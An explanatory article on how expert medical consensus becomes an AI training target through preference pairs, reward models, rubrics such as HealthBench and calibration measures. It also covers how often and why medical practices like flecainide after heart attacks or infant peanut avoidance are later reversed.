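# Aligning AI models to expert consensus that later reverses

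## How expert judgement becomes a training target

Paediatricians once told many parents to keep peanuts away from their infants, advice that a large trial later overturned. A language model rewarded for agreeing with those paediatricians would have learned to repeat their advice.

Companies that build AI models rely on doctors, scientists and other professionals to define a good answer. For many questions they have no other standard, because nobody can run a clinical trial each time someone asks a chatbot about a rash. Developers therefore turn expert consensus, the view that most qualified people in a field hold at a given date, into a training target, which is whatever the model earns reward for matching. The target may be a label, a line on a marking sheet, a score from another model or a written rule. When the experts later change their minds, the target stays the same until somebody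 edits it, and a model already trained on it keeps the old answer.

OpenAI has physicians review example responses, and their reviews become marking criteria. The company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 responses, and that more than 230 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week.

### From a comparison to a reward

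The simplest way to collect a judgement is to show an expert two answers to the same question and ask which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting record as the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The record leaves out the expert's reasons, so a physician who rejected an answer because of a drug interaction leaves the same record as one who found it rude. Labelers also work under time pressure and sometimes prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

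Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, documented nearly every stage of this process. They took 7,034 medical questions with two answers each and asked three physicians to pick the better answer. Lay users had already made the same choice, and the physicians agreed with them only 60 to 64 percent of the time, which is a fair argument for using physicians. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2 percent of the questions and split two to one on the rest, roughly 3,150 questions. The team kept the majority's choice as the "clinician consensus preference" and had a language model draft marking criteria from it. The model's prompt included the question, the two answers and which one was preferred, but not how the physicians had voted.

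Developers can also use such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers no expert has seen. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of text. The standard training method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", so the left side is the probability that the expert picks y₁ over y₂. The reward model gives each answer to that prompt a score, r. The sigmoid function, σ, converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If y₁ leads by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if it leads by 3, the probability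 is 0.95.

Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), averaged over all the recorded pairs. This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would leave every probability unchanged. That is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

The formula also shows the effect of keeping only the majority vote. If developers train on all three votes from a two-to-one split, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the majority's choice is 2/3, a lead of ln 2, or about 0.69. If they train on only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling however large the lead grows. Other training examples will limit the lead in practice, but nothing in that pair does. Keeping all the votes doesn't fully solve the problem, because a lead of 0.69 may mean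 that experts are divided on a vital point, or that they all find the two answers about equally good and choose a little erratically.

### Rubrics and the case of HealthBench

A rubric is a list of criteria with points, written by experts, that a grader uses to mark an answer. It keeps more of the expert's thinking than a bare choice does, because each criterion describes something the expert wanted to see. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the benchmark involved 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and that it contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, gives HealthBench's median as 11 criteria per conversation.

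Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public re-implementation, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for sending her to her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The score is the net points divided by the 22 positive points available. An answer that does everything right scores 1.0. One that ignores her fear of needles and invents a clinical detail, but otherwise does everything right, scores (5 + 7 + 4 − 8)/22, or 0.36.

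Each criterion in that example has a sentence, a point value and tags for skill and topic, but no date or source. The points show how much a physician cares about an item but don't measure how good the evidence for it is. A criterion from 2005 that read "advises delaying peanuts until age three", worth 7 points, would have looked just like the item on safety monitoring. HealthBench has a theme for responding under uncertainty, with 1,071 conversations, but it tests whether the model hedges, and the criteria themselves are written without any statement of uncertainty.

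OpenAI also released a consensus subset of 3,671 conversations, marked on 34 criteria. According to a launch report by the news site AiNews, a criterion counts for a conversation only if a majority of several physicians agreed that it was appropriate there. These criteria mostly concern conduct, such as sending emergencies to hospital or asking for missing information, and such guidance will probably remain valid. Criteria that depend on medical facts are more likely to become outdated. About a third of all HealthBench criteria, some 16,000, carry the accuracy tag, and most of those apply to only one conversation each. Even a majority rule would do little to protect them from becoming outdated, since the peanut advice had official backing while it was current.

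A model, rather than a physician, grades the answers in HealthBench. The grader, GPT-4.1 in the original version, takes the conversation and one criterion at a time and returns a verdict of "met" or "not met". To check this grader, OpenAI collected verdicts from physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of them, from 186 physicians, on 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. (Macro F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the two verdicts so that a grader cannot score well by always answering "met".) The model agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55 to 75 percent.

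The physicians split on 22.5 percent of the combinations. Since 94.1 percent of the combinations had exactly two graders, a split usually means one against one, with no majority. These splits mostly don't track medical uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 13.4 percent of the cases that a separate panel had tagged as purely a matter of genuine medical uncertainty, and on 13.2 percent of the cases with no uncertainty. Disagreement rose to 28.0 percent where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information. The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, so they may well have agreed that a hedged answer suited an unsettled question. Still, even if a developer kept every vote, the votes would be a poor guide to how well founded the underlying advice is.

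Scores also depend on the grader. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, tested the open model Qwen3-32B on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations. It scored 0.147 when graded by GPT-4.1 and 0.288 when it graded itself. Clearer rubrics may not fix this. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting rubrics for clarity increased model graders' agreement with each other but not with humans, and on HealthBench it had no effect on either.

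*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to HealthBench built from physicians' own conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians. Its 525 tasks were chosen from 15,079 candidates, and about a third are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. Three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric over three phases. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 0.437, while ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 0.590. Once a model meets physicians' criteria better than physicians do, a larger share of the remaining possible errors lies in the criteria themselves. Some of the criteria plainly rest on old findings. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, traced failures of their own company's system on the benchmark to specific pieces of knowledge it lacked, including a 2004 meta-analysis of enteral nutrition (feeding through the gut, often by tube).

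### Principles, constitutions and guidelines

Rubrics are expensive to write. Lyu and colleagues paid for 632 hours of physicians' time to cover their 7,034 questions. They then worked with physicians to condense the rubrics into 119 general principles, and had a model turn the principles into rubrics for another 16,872 questions that no physician had annotated. Under one principle, the model should state its limits and avoid a definitive diagnosis when a serious problem needs an in-person examination. With this method, a small model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 5.2 to 27.2 percent on the hard HealthBench conversations. It reached 22.9 percent when trained on the physician-revised rubrics alone. *Health-SCORE* (2026) also found that reusable rubrics do about as well as rubrics that people write for each question.

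Each question drew on about 23 principles, so the average principle affected the marking of some 3,200 questions. Reusing principles this way takes little effort, but an outdated principle would affect as many questions as a sound one.

A constitution, or specification, is a document of principles and rules for a model's general behaviour. Developers use it in training or evaluation, often by having a model judge answers against the text. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are the best known. People can at least read a constitution and revise its sentences, but a revision affects the model only through more training or through the instructions the model receives when it runs.

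Another method skips the marking and takes its training targets directly from official guidance. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) generated about 130,000 questions from 14,192 clinical guidelines that a 2023 project had collected. A teacher model attempted each question eight times, and the team dropped the questions on which it never reached the labelled answer, around 8 percent of the multiple-choice material. The filter is meant to remove errors and probably does. But it also keeps questions on which the teacher repeats a guideline's outdated answer. If the teacher instead consistently gives an answer based on newer evidence that contradicts the guideline, the filter drops the question just as it would if the teacher were wrong, and nobody learns that there was a conflict.

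The same project shows a problem with simply banning old advice. It originally prompted the generating model to avoid "outdated" treatments. The clinicians on the panel narrowed that instruction because it could backfire in places with few resources, where an older treatment may be the only one available.

### Optimising against the score

The last step is to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it writes answers that score well. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the usual objective. Training maximises the average of

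r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the model it started from, and λ sets the price of moving away from that starting point. The solution is known: the ideal model multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(d/λ), where d is the difference in their rewards.

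If the reward model accurately captured the earlier two-to-one split as a lead of 0.69, and the two answers were equally likely at the start, then with λ = 1 the trained model gives the majority's answer twice as often as the minority's, just as the panel did. With λ = 0.1, it gives the majority's answer 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as often, so this step can almost eliminate a dissent that the vote and the reward model preserved.

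Rubric scores can replace r. OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but Ye and colleagues used 4,000 of its conversations for training. For each one, the model wrote four answers and graded them itself against the physicians' criteria. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.147 to 0.500 on the 1,000 hard conversations, which were not in the training set. Its answers also became wordier and harder to read. These results are strong evidence that a model learns what a rubric rewards, but weaker evidence that it learns individual medical facts this way, because the largest gains were in completeness and context awareness.

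After training, a judgement exists only as small changes spread across the model's weights, so a developer cannot look it up there and find its date and source.

### Calibration

Developers can read a model's degree of confidence in an answer from its output probabilities or from a confidence level given in the answer itself. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. A well-calibrated model is right about 90 percent of the time when its confidence is 90 percent.

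There are two common measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Five questions are far too few for a real measurement, but they are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model recommends avoiding peanuts, and the answer key changes after the trial:

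| Question | Confidence | Old key | Squared error | New key | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peanuts | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | wrong | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | right | 0.01 |
| C | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | right | 0.01 |
| D | 0.6 | right | 0.16 | right | 0.16 |
| E | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 | wrong | 0.36 |
| Brier score | | | 0.11 | | 0.27 |

Under the old key, all three answers given with 0.9 confidence are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. One of the two answers given with 0.6 confidence is correct, so that gap is also 0.1. The expected calibration error is (3/5 × 0.1) + (2/5 × 0.1) = 0.10. Under the new key, only two of the three answers at 0.9 are correct, so the gap for that group grows to 0.233 and the error rises to (3/5 × 0.233) + (2/5 × 0.1) = 0.18.

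The model gave the same answers with the same confidence both times. Before the trial, its developers could not have seen the problem from these scores, because they were checking the model against the same consensus they had used to train it.

A developer who learns that the peanut advice has been reversed therefore faces three questions. How could the rubric or the reward model have recorded from the start that this judgement was open to revision, and what would change it? How would anyone find which of tens of thousands of criteria a new trial has made outdated? And how can the developer retrain the model on the new judgement without changing its other answers or its confidence in them?

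## What a medical reversal is and how often it happens

A medical reversal happens when a better study shows that an established practice is no better than doing less, or than the practice it replaced. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) counts only reversals shown by randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. A practice is established if doctors already use it outside research. A promising drug that fails its first large trial is not a reversal, because doctors weren't yet prescribing it.

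On this definition, the old practice never did what people used it for. In UChicago Medicine's *Forward motion*, Adam Cifu, a physician who worked on the idea with the oncologist Vinay Prasad, distinguishes these treatments from ones that worked and then stopped working, saying, "We were wrong all along."

Medical advice also changes for other reasons, and a developer who treats every change as a reversal will sometimes correct a model in the wrong way. The most common of these reasons is replacement, in which a sound practice gives way to a better one. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* gives the example of alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug that worked for heart attacks, and its more effective successor, tenecteplase. A model that still recommends alteplase gives second-best advice, but it may be the best advice for a hospital that doesn't stock tenecteplase.

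Refinement narrows advice to the patients it helps. Regulators approved the lung cancer drugs erlotinib and gefitinib for patients whose earlier treatment had failed, and several later trials found no gain in survival. Further studies showed that the patients who responded were those whose tumours had certain abnormalities in the EGFR gene, as Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021) recount in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*. This counts as a reversal if the practice is defined as giving the drugs to everyone at that stage of the disease, but not if it is defined as giving them to patients with the abnormalities, which still makes sense. The same difficulty arises with sertraline and mirtazapine, which Herrera-Perez and colleagues list as reversals. These antidepressants did no better than placebo for depression in people with Alzheimer's disease, but doctors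 still prescribe both to other people with depression. A claim of reversal therefore needs to name the treatment, the patients, the purpose and the alternative.

Sometimes doctors reverse their advice because conditions have changed. For decades they recommended aspirin to prevent first heart attacks. Ruchon, Grad and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, point out that the population's risk of heart disease then fell, partly because fewer people smoked. Aspirin therefore had fewer heart attacks to prevent, and doctors now think that its harm to the stomach and gut outweighs the benefit. The old advice may have been right for patients at the time.

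Expert advice can reverse because values change, even when there are no new facts. A 2013 review of breast cancer screening, which Herrera-Perez and colleagues quote, estimated that a woman was ten times as likely to be seriously harmed by overdiagnosis as to benefit from screening. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have troubled her. Two panels could accept those figures and still give opposite advice if one cared much more about preventing a death than about sparing several women unnecessary treatment.

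Finally, a journal may retract a paper for error or fraud, which leaves open whether the treatment works. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025) describes a check of 374 trials from 18 systematic reviews, which combine all the trials on a question. The checkers judged 95 trials too untrustworthy to include, and leaving them out made an important difference to six of the reviews. The treatments lost some of their supporting evidence, but nobody had shown that they don't work.

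### Heart-rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. By the late 1980s doctors were prescribing encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats, because they believed this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. The investigators first tried these two drugs and a third, moricizine, on 2,309 patients, then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed.

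Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives a relative risk of death of 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

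CAST meets every part of the definition, and the drugs turned out to harm these patients. But according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026), doctors then applied the result too widely, withholding flecainide from people with many heart conditions that the trial hadn't covered. More than three quarters of the participants had entered the trial within 30 days of a heart attack, and only about a fifth had a left ventricle that pumped out more than half its blood with each beat. Newer studies suggest that flecainide may be safe for some of the patients the trial didn't cover, though most of these studies are observational, and in one large cohort patients with obstructed coronary arteries did worse on drugs of this class than on an alternative. Flecainide also remains a standard drug for atrial fibrillation in people without structural heart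 disease. The right correction after CAST was to stop giving these drugs to suppress extra beats after a heart attack, so a model that learned simply that flecainide is dangerous would have made a new error.

### Peanuts in infancy

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until the age of three. The advice was dropped before a trial discredited it. Healio's *LEAP* (2015) notes that the recommendations to avoid allergenic foods were withdrawn in 2008, and that studies had failed to show that avoidance prevents allergy.

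Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) then ran the LEAP trial, reported in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*. They randomly assigned 640 infants aged 4 to 10 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until age five. At the start, 542 of the infants had no reaction to peanut on a skin test. In that group, 13.7 percent of the children who avoided peanut were allergic to it by age five, compared with 1.9 percent of those who ate it. Eating peanut therefore prevented about one allergy for every eight or nine infants who ate it.

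LEAP fits the definition less neatly than CAST does. The trial had no group whose parents received no advice, so it can't show whether avoidance was worse than leaving families alone. The result could also be called a replacement, with early feeding as the new and better practice. Calling it a reversal still makes sense, because avoidance was supposed to prevent allergy and did far worse at that than the early feeding it forbade.

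Until 2008, official bodies recommended avoiding peanut, and they then had no firm advice for several years. In 2017, US guidelines recommended introducing peanut at four to six months for infants with severe eczema or egg allergy, after an allergy test where needed. A rubric written in 2010 could have correctly penalised a model for telling parents to avoid peanut. It could also have penalised the model for telling them to introduce it early, a penalty that would have been wrong by 2017.

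### Menopausal hormone therapy

Medical opinion on hormone therapy for the menopause has changed several times. Herrera-Perez and colleagues trace the treatment's use to the 1940s. In the 1970s, studies linked oestrogen taken alone to cancer of the womb lining, and doctors added a second hormone to counter that risk. By the 1990s, hormones were among the most widely prescribed drugs. Many women took them for hot flushes, but doctors also recommended them to prevent heart disease, largely because women who took hormones had fewer heart attacks than women who didn't.

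The Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, tested this by giving 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes and 8 more invasive breast cancers than on placebo, but 5 fewer hip fractures and 6 fewer colorectal cancers. The differences were small for any one woman, but they meant that the case for giving hormones to healthy women as a preventive no longer held.

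Many doctors and patients concluded more broadly that hormone therapy was too dangerous to use at all. The trial was poor evidence for that conclusion because its participants were 63 on average, while most women who want help with hot flushes are around 50. Later analyses by age found smaller absolute risks in the younger women. The trial's 2013 overview, which Herrera-Perez and colleagues use as their evidence of a reversal, describes a complex pattern of risks and benefits and advises against using hormones to prevent chronic disease. A 2015 review that they also cite found no effect of hormone therapy on deaths from all causes.

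In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it was having the boxed warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia removed from hormone therapy products. It kept the warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act throughout the body. No new trial had shown that hormones prevent heart disease, so the 2002 reversal still stands for the purpose and the patients it concerned. The agency revised the warning to everyone else. A developer who had trained a model to discourage all hormone therapy in response to the 2002 trial would now have to undo part of that work.

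### Counting reversals

Cases like these are easy to collect, but they can't show how common reversals are. To measure that, researchers have gone through whole journals. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read every original article that the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 that concerned a medical practice, 981 examined a new practice and 363 an established one. Of those 363, 146 (40.2 percent) reversed the practice, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive.

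Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) turned this into the claim that "About 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective". The survey did not find this, because it counted published tests of established practices, and most established practices were not tested in that journal in that decade.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues extended the count to JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017, and to the New England Journal from 2011 to 2017. They considered only randomised trials. Two reviewers independently coded each trial, first by whether the practice was novel or established, then by whether the result was positive, negative or inconclusive. A negative result for an established practice counted as a tentative reversal. The team then looked for a systematic review of the same practice and dropped the reversal if the review contradicted it.

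The study started with 3,017 randomised trials. Of these, 1,373 tested novel practices and 1,229 tested established practices with positive or inconclusive results, which left 415 tentative reversals. Systematic reviews contradicted 19 of those, leaving 396. The study reports this as 13 percent of all the trials. But a trial of a novel practice can't produce a reversal, so the more useful figure is 24 percent of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices.

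Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive about 109. The other 78 had no systematic review. The confirmed reversals make up 13 percent of the tests of established practices, compared with 24 percent for all 396. Reviews that reached a conclusion contradicted 19 of 228 tentative reversals, or about one in twelve. A developer who updates a model after every negative trial would therefore sometimes update it based on a mistaken result.

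Haslam and colleagues applied nearly the same method to three cancer journals and found a lower rate. Ruchon and colleagues instead took 408 trials from 2002 to 2005 that a service for family doctors had summarised because the trials were sound and measured outcomes that matter to patients. They checked each finding against the 2019 content of DynaMed, a clinical reference work. Later evidence had contradicted 35 of the findings, or 9 percent.

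| Survey | Sample | Reversals | Share of sample | Share of tests of established practices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prasad and colleagues | 1,344 articles, one general journal, 2001–2010 | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 3,017 trials, three general journals, 2003–2017 | 396 | 13% | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 1,542 trials, three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 64 | 4% | 13% |
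| Ruchon and colleagues | 408 trials relevant to primary care, 2002–2005 | 35 | 9% | does not apply |

The last row counts evidence reversals, a broader category than the other rows measure. *Evidence Reversal* (Sutton, Quereshi and Martin, 2018) uses the term for any case in which new and stronger evidence contradicts an existing claim, whether or not doctors had acted on the claim. Only 18 of the 35 reversals went from favouring a treatment to not favouring it. The other 17 went the opposite way. For example, a 2003 trial of 184 children with sore throats found that the steroid dexamethasone made no important difference to how soon the pain eased, but a 2009 review of eight trials found that steroids brought relief about six hours sooner.

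Of the four surveys, the one by Ruchon and colleagues is closest to a developer's position, because it starts with claims that looked good at one date and follows them forward. Its 9 percent reversal rate could be too low, since the team counted a finding as not reversed even when nobody had studied the question again. The findings also came from trials that had passed a quality check, so a developer whose training targets rest on expert opinion should probably expect a higher rate, but none of these surveys gives one.

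All four samples end by 2018. A more recent publication, *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* (2026), is a plan for a new study. It describes an earlier study of intensive care, which found that researchers had tried to reproduce the result for only 66 of the 158 practices that trials had examined. More than half of those attempts gave a result inconsistent with the original.

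### Why these rates don't apply to a random recommendation

The 24 percent can't be used to estimate how many of HealthBench's 16,000 or so accuracy criteria are wrong, because researchers don't randomly choose which practices to test.

Suppose medicine has 1,000 established practices and 100 of them are useless. Researchers have some idea which ones are useless, so they test 30 percent of the useless practices and 10 percent of the sound ones, or 30 useless practices and 90 sound ones. If every trial gets the right answer, 25 percent of the trials are reversals, although only 10 percent of the practices are useless.

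Suppose instead that 400 of the 1,000 practices are useless, but their defenders discourage trials, so researchers test only 10 percent of them and 20 percent of the sound ones. That makes 40 tests of useless practices and 120 of sound ones. Again 25 percent of the trials are reversals, so we can't distinguish this case from the previous one by surveying trials.

The neurologist Steven Novella leans towards the first. He argues on Science-Based Medicine, a site that examines medical claims, that if researchers felt a need to study a practice, it was already in question. That seems right for many trials, but a great deal of medicine has had no adequate test, and nobody knows how many of the untested practices a trial would support. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) cites one analysis in which the evidence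 could neither support nor refute 49 percent of the interventions that systematic reviews had covered, and another in which 48 percent of the American College of Cardiology's recommendations were based only on expert opinion.

Journals' choices about what to publish can also affect the measured reversal rate. Leading journals may favour trials that overturn common practice because the results are surprising, which would raise the rate. But many negative trials are never published, which would lower it. The difference between 40 percent in one prestigious journal and 13 percent in three cancer journals could reflect editors' preferences, the specialty, how the articles were coded or all of these.

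How the survey defined "established" matters even more for AI training. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if they could prove that anyone used it outside a trial. When a peer reviewer asked whether this was "overly permissive", they replied that use might range "from some use to near total use". Their list therefore includes delivering babies straight after the waters break early, at 34 weeks or later, which the main British and American professional bodies supported. It also includes wearable fitness trackers for weight loss. People in that trial lost 3.5 kg with a tracker and 5.9 kg without one, which is useful to know, but it's hard to believe that doctors had ever reached a consensus on trackers. Expert consensus failed only where experts had agreed on the practice, as with early delivery, and the survey doesn't count those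 reversals separately.

Another problem is that a trial was coded as negative if it missed its main goal, even when a worthwhile benefit remained possible. In a British trial of 160,921 women, annual mammograms from about age 40 were associated with 17 percent fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the confidence interval ran from 34 percent fewer to 4 percent more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list this as a reversal of screening for women in their forties. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, recommended mammograms every two years from age 40, so a model that had treated the practice as refuted would again have been at odds with official advice.

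### How weak practices become established

Many reversed practices had some evidence behind them, but it concerned a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, rather than that outcome itself. The drugs in CAST, for example, had been shown to suppress extra heartbeats. Researchers often use surrogates because they are quick and cheap to measure. A trial that counts heartbeats needs fewer patients and less time than one that counts deaths.

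Prasad and Ioannidis describe the same problem with the Wingspan stent, a device that props open narrowed arteries in the brain. In 2005 the FDA allowed doctors to use it after a study without a control group showed that it widened the arteries. In the first randomised trial, published in 2011, 14.7 percent of patients with the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8 percent of those who had only medical treatment. Only a few hundred American patients ever received the stent, because Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had decided in 2006 to pay for it only within a randomised trial.

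A plausible mechanism can be just as persuasive. Compression stockings squeeze the legs, which should keep blood from pooling and clotting, and national guidelines recommended them for patients who had just had a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 of these patients, 10 percent of those with thigh-length stockings developed a deep clot, compared with 10.5 percent of those without. Problems such as skin damage affected 5 percent of the patients with stockings and 1 percent of those without.

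The case for hormone therapy rested mainly on observational studies, which compare people who chose a treatment with people who didn't. Women who chose hormones already tended to be healthier and better off, so they would probably have had fewer heart attacks anyway. Even a randomised trial can mislead if it is small. In 2016, the FDA approved olaratumab for sarcoma, a group of soft-tissue and bone cancers, based on one such trial, and thousands of patients received it. As Haslam and colleagues report, a larger trial in 2019 found no gain in survival, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

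Companies can also help produce the consensus. In *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Leefmann (2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of the heart-rhythm drugs and accepts it for the sake of argument. On Holman's account, the FDA and drug companies held a conference to settle whether trials had to count deaths or could count suppressed extra heartbeats. Most speakers favoured counting heartbeats, and the chairman, who had industry support, kept critics from debating the point. The cardiologist Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats cause sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. Doctors who weren't at the conference saw agreement among experts and heard little of the dissent. If Holman is right, an AI developer who had collected those doctors' preferences would have recorded a consensus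 that the specialists did not share.

### How long refuted practices last

Reversals usually come years after doctors adopt a practice. In the cancer survey by Haslam and colleagues, doctors had been using a practice for a median of 9 years (range 1 to 50) before the trial that reversed it. These are minimum figures, because the team dated each practice from published evidence of its use, and doctors may have started earlier.

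What happens after a reversal varies a great deal. Sales of encainide, flecainide and related drugs fell by 75 percent after CAST (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997, *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*). That was unusually fast. The drugs had been on the market for only two or three years, and the trial had shown that they killed people, which is harder to dismiss than a lack of benefit.

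Stents are used to treat stable angina, a predictable chest pain on exertion. In 2007 a trial called COURAGE found that routinely opening patients' narrowed coronary arteries, usually with a stent, was no better than starting with good medical treatment. Prasad and Ioannidis report that the number of these procedures in the US fell by 13 percent in the following month but had returned to its old level by 2010. A panel of cardiologists comparing two chatbot answers in 2010 might well have preferred the one that recommended a stent. Their votes would have accurately reflected current practice, even though the best evidence had contradicted it for three years.

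Prasad and Ioannidis describe how defenders of a refuted practice criticise the trial, look for a subgroup that seems to benefit, run new studies with less demanding outcomes, or pool the results with those of different patients. Guidelines can then endorse the practice. After COURAGE, a 2012 trial called FAME 2 used pressure measurements to choose which arteries to treat. Patients who received stents needed fewer later procedures, but they were no less likely to die of heart disease or to have a heart attack or stroke. COURAGE had already found a similar advantage in later procedures. It took 12 stents to avoid one later procedure in COURAGE and 10 in FAME 2.

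Some of these defences are reasonable, since a treatment that fails on average may still help particular patients, as erlotinib did. Prasad and Ioannidis propose judging a defence by whether its evidence uses outcomes and comparison groups at least as rigorous as those in the study that contradicted the practice.

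## When agreement among experts is evidence of truth

A cardiologist who routinely put stents in patients with stable angina in 2010 had plenty of company and, on the best evidence, was wrong. Cases like this might persuade a developer to stop training models on what experts agree about. But the argument for doing so is a serious one:

1. Experts are right about their own field more often than other people are.
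2. When many of them agree, their agreement is further evidence that they are right.
3. A model can't do better than the experts unaided.
4. So developers should train the model to match the experts.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion is ambiguous, because a model can match the experts' answer without matching their certainty. Suppose that 98 percent of paediatricians in 2001 told parents of high-risk infants to avoid peanuts. A model should then have been almost sure that paediatricians gave this advice, but much less sure that avoiding peanuts prevents allergy, since nobody had run a trial. A reward for agreeing with paediatricians does not distinguish between what they advised and whether the advice works.

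The assumption that experts are usually right is most reliable where mistakes show up quickly. An anaesthetist whose patient wakes during surgery learns of the mistake at once. Doctors who prescribed hormones to prevent heart disease had no such feedback. At the rate the Women's Health Initiative found, a doctor with 500 women on hormones would have seen roughly one extra coronary event every three years, and it would have looked like any other heart attack. Although the doctor knew far more medicine than the patients did, experience would have helped very little in judging whether hormones prevented heart disease.

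### What a majority adds

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic mathematics of agreement, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

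Take eleven experts who are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, so its chance of being right is

P = Σ C(11, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11, which comes to 0.92

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k experts out of eleven. If instead all eleven learned the answer from one textbook and repeat it, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 70 percent of the time, exactly as often as the textbook. Real panels fall somewhere between:

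| Eleven experts | Each is right | The majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent on every question | 70% | 92% |
| Independent on half the questions, repeating one source on the rest | 70% | 81% |
| Repeating one source on every question | 70% | 70% |
| Independent, but the available evidence misleads them | 40% | 25% |

The last row shows the theorem working in reverse. When something pushes each expert below one half, adding experts makes the majority worse.

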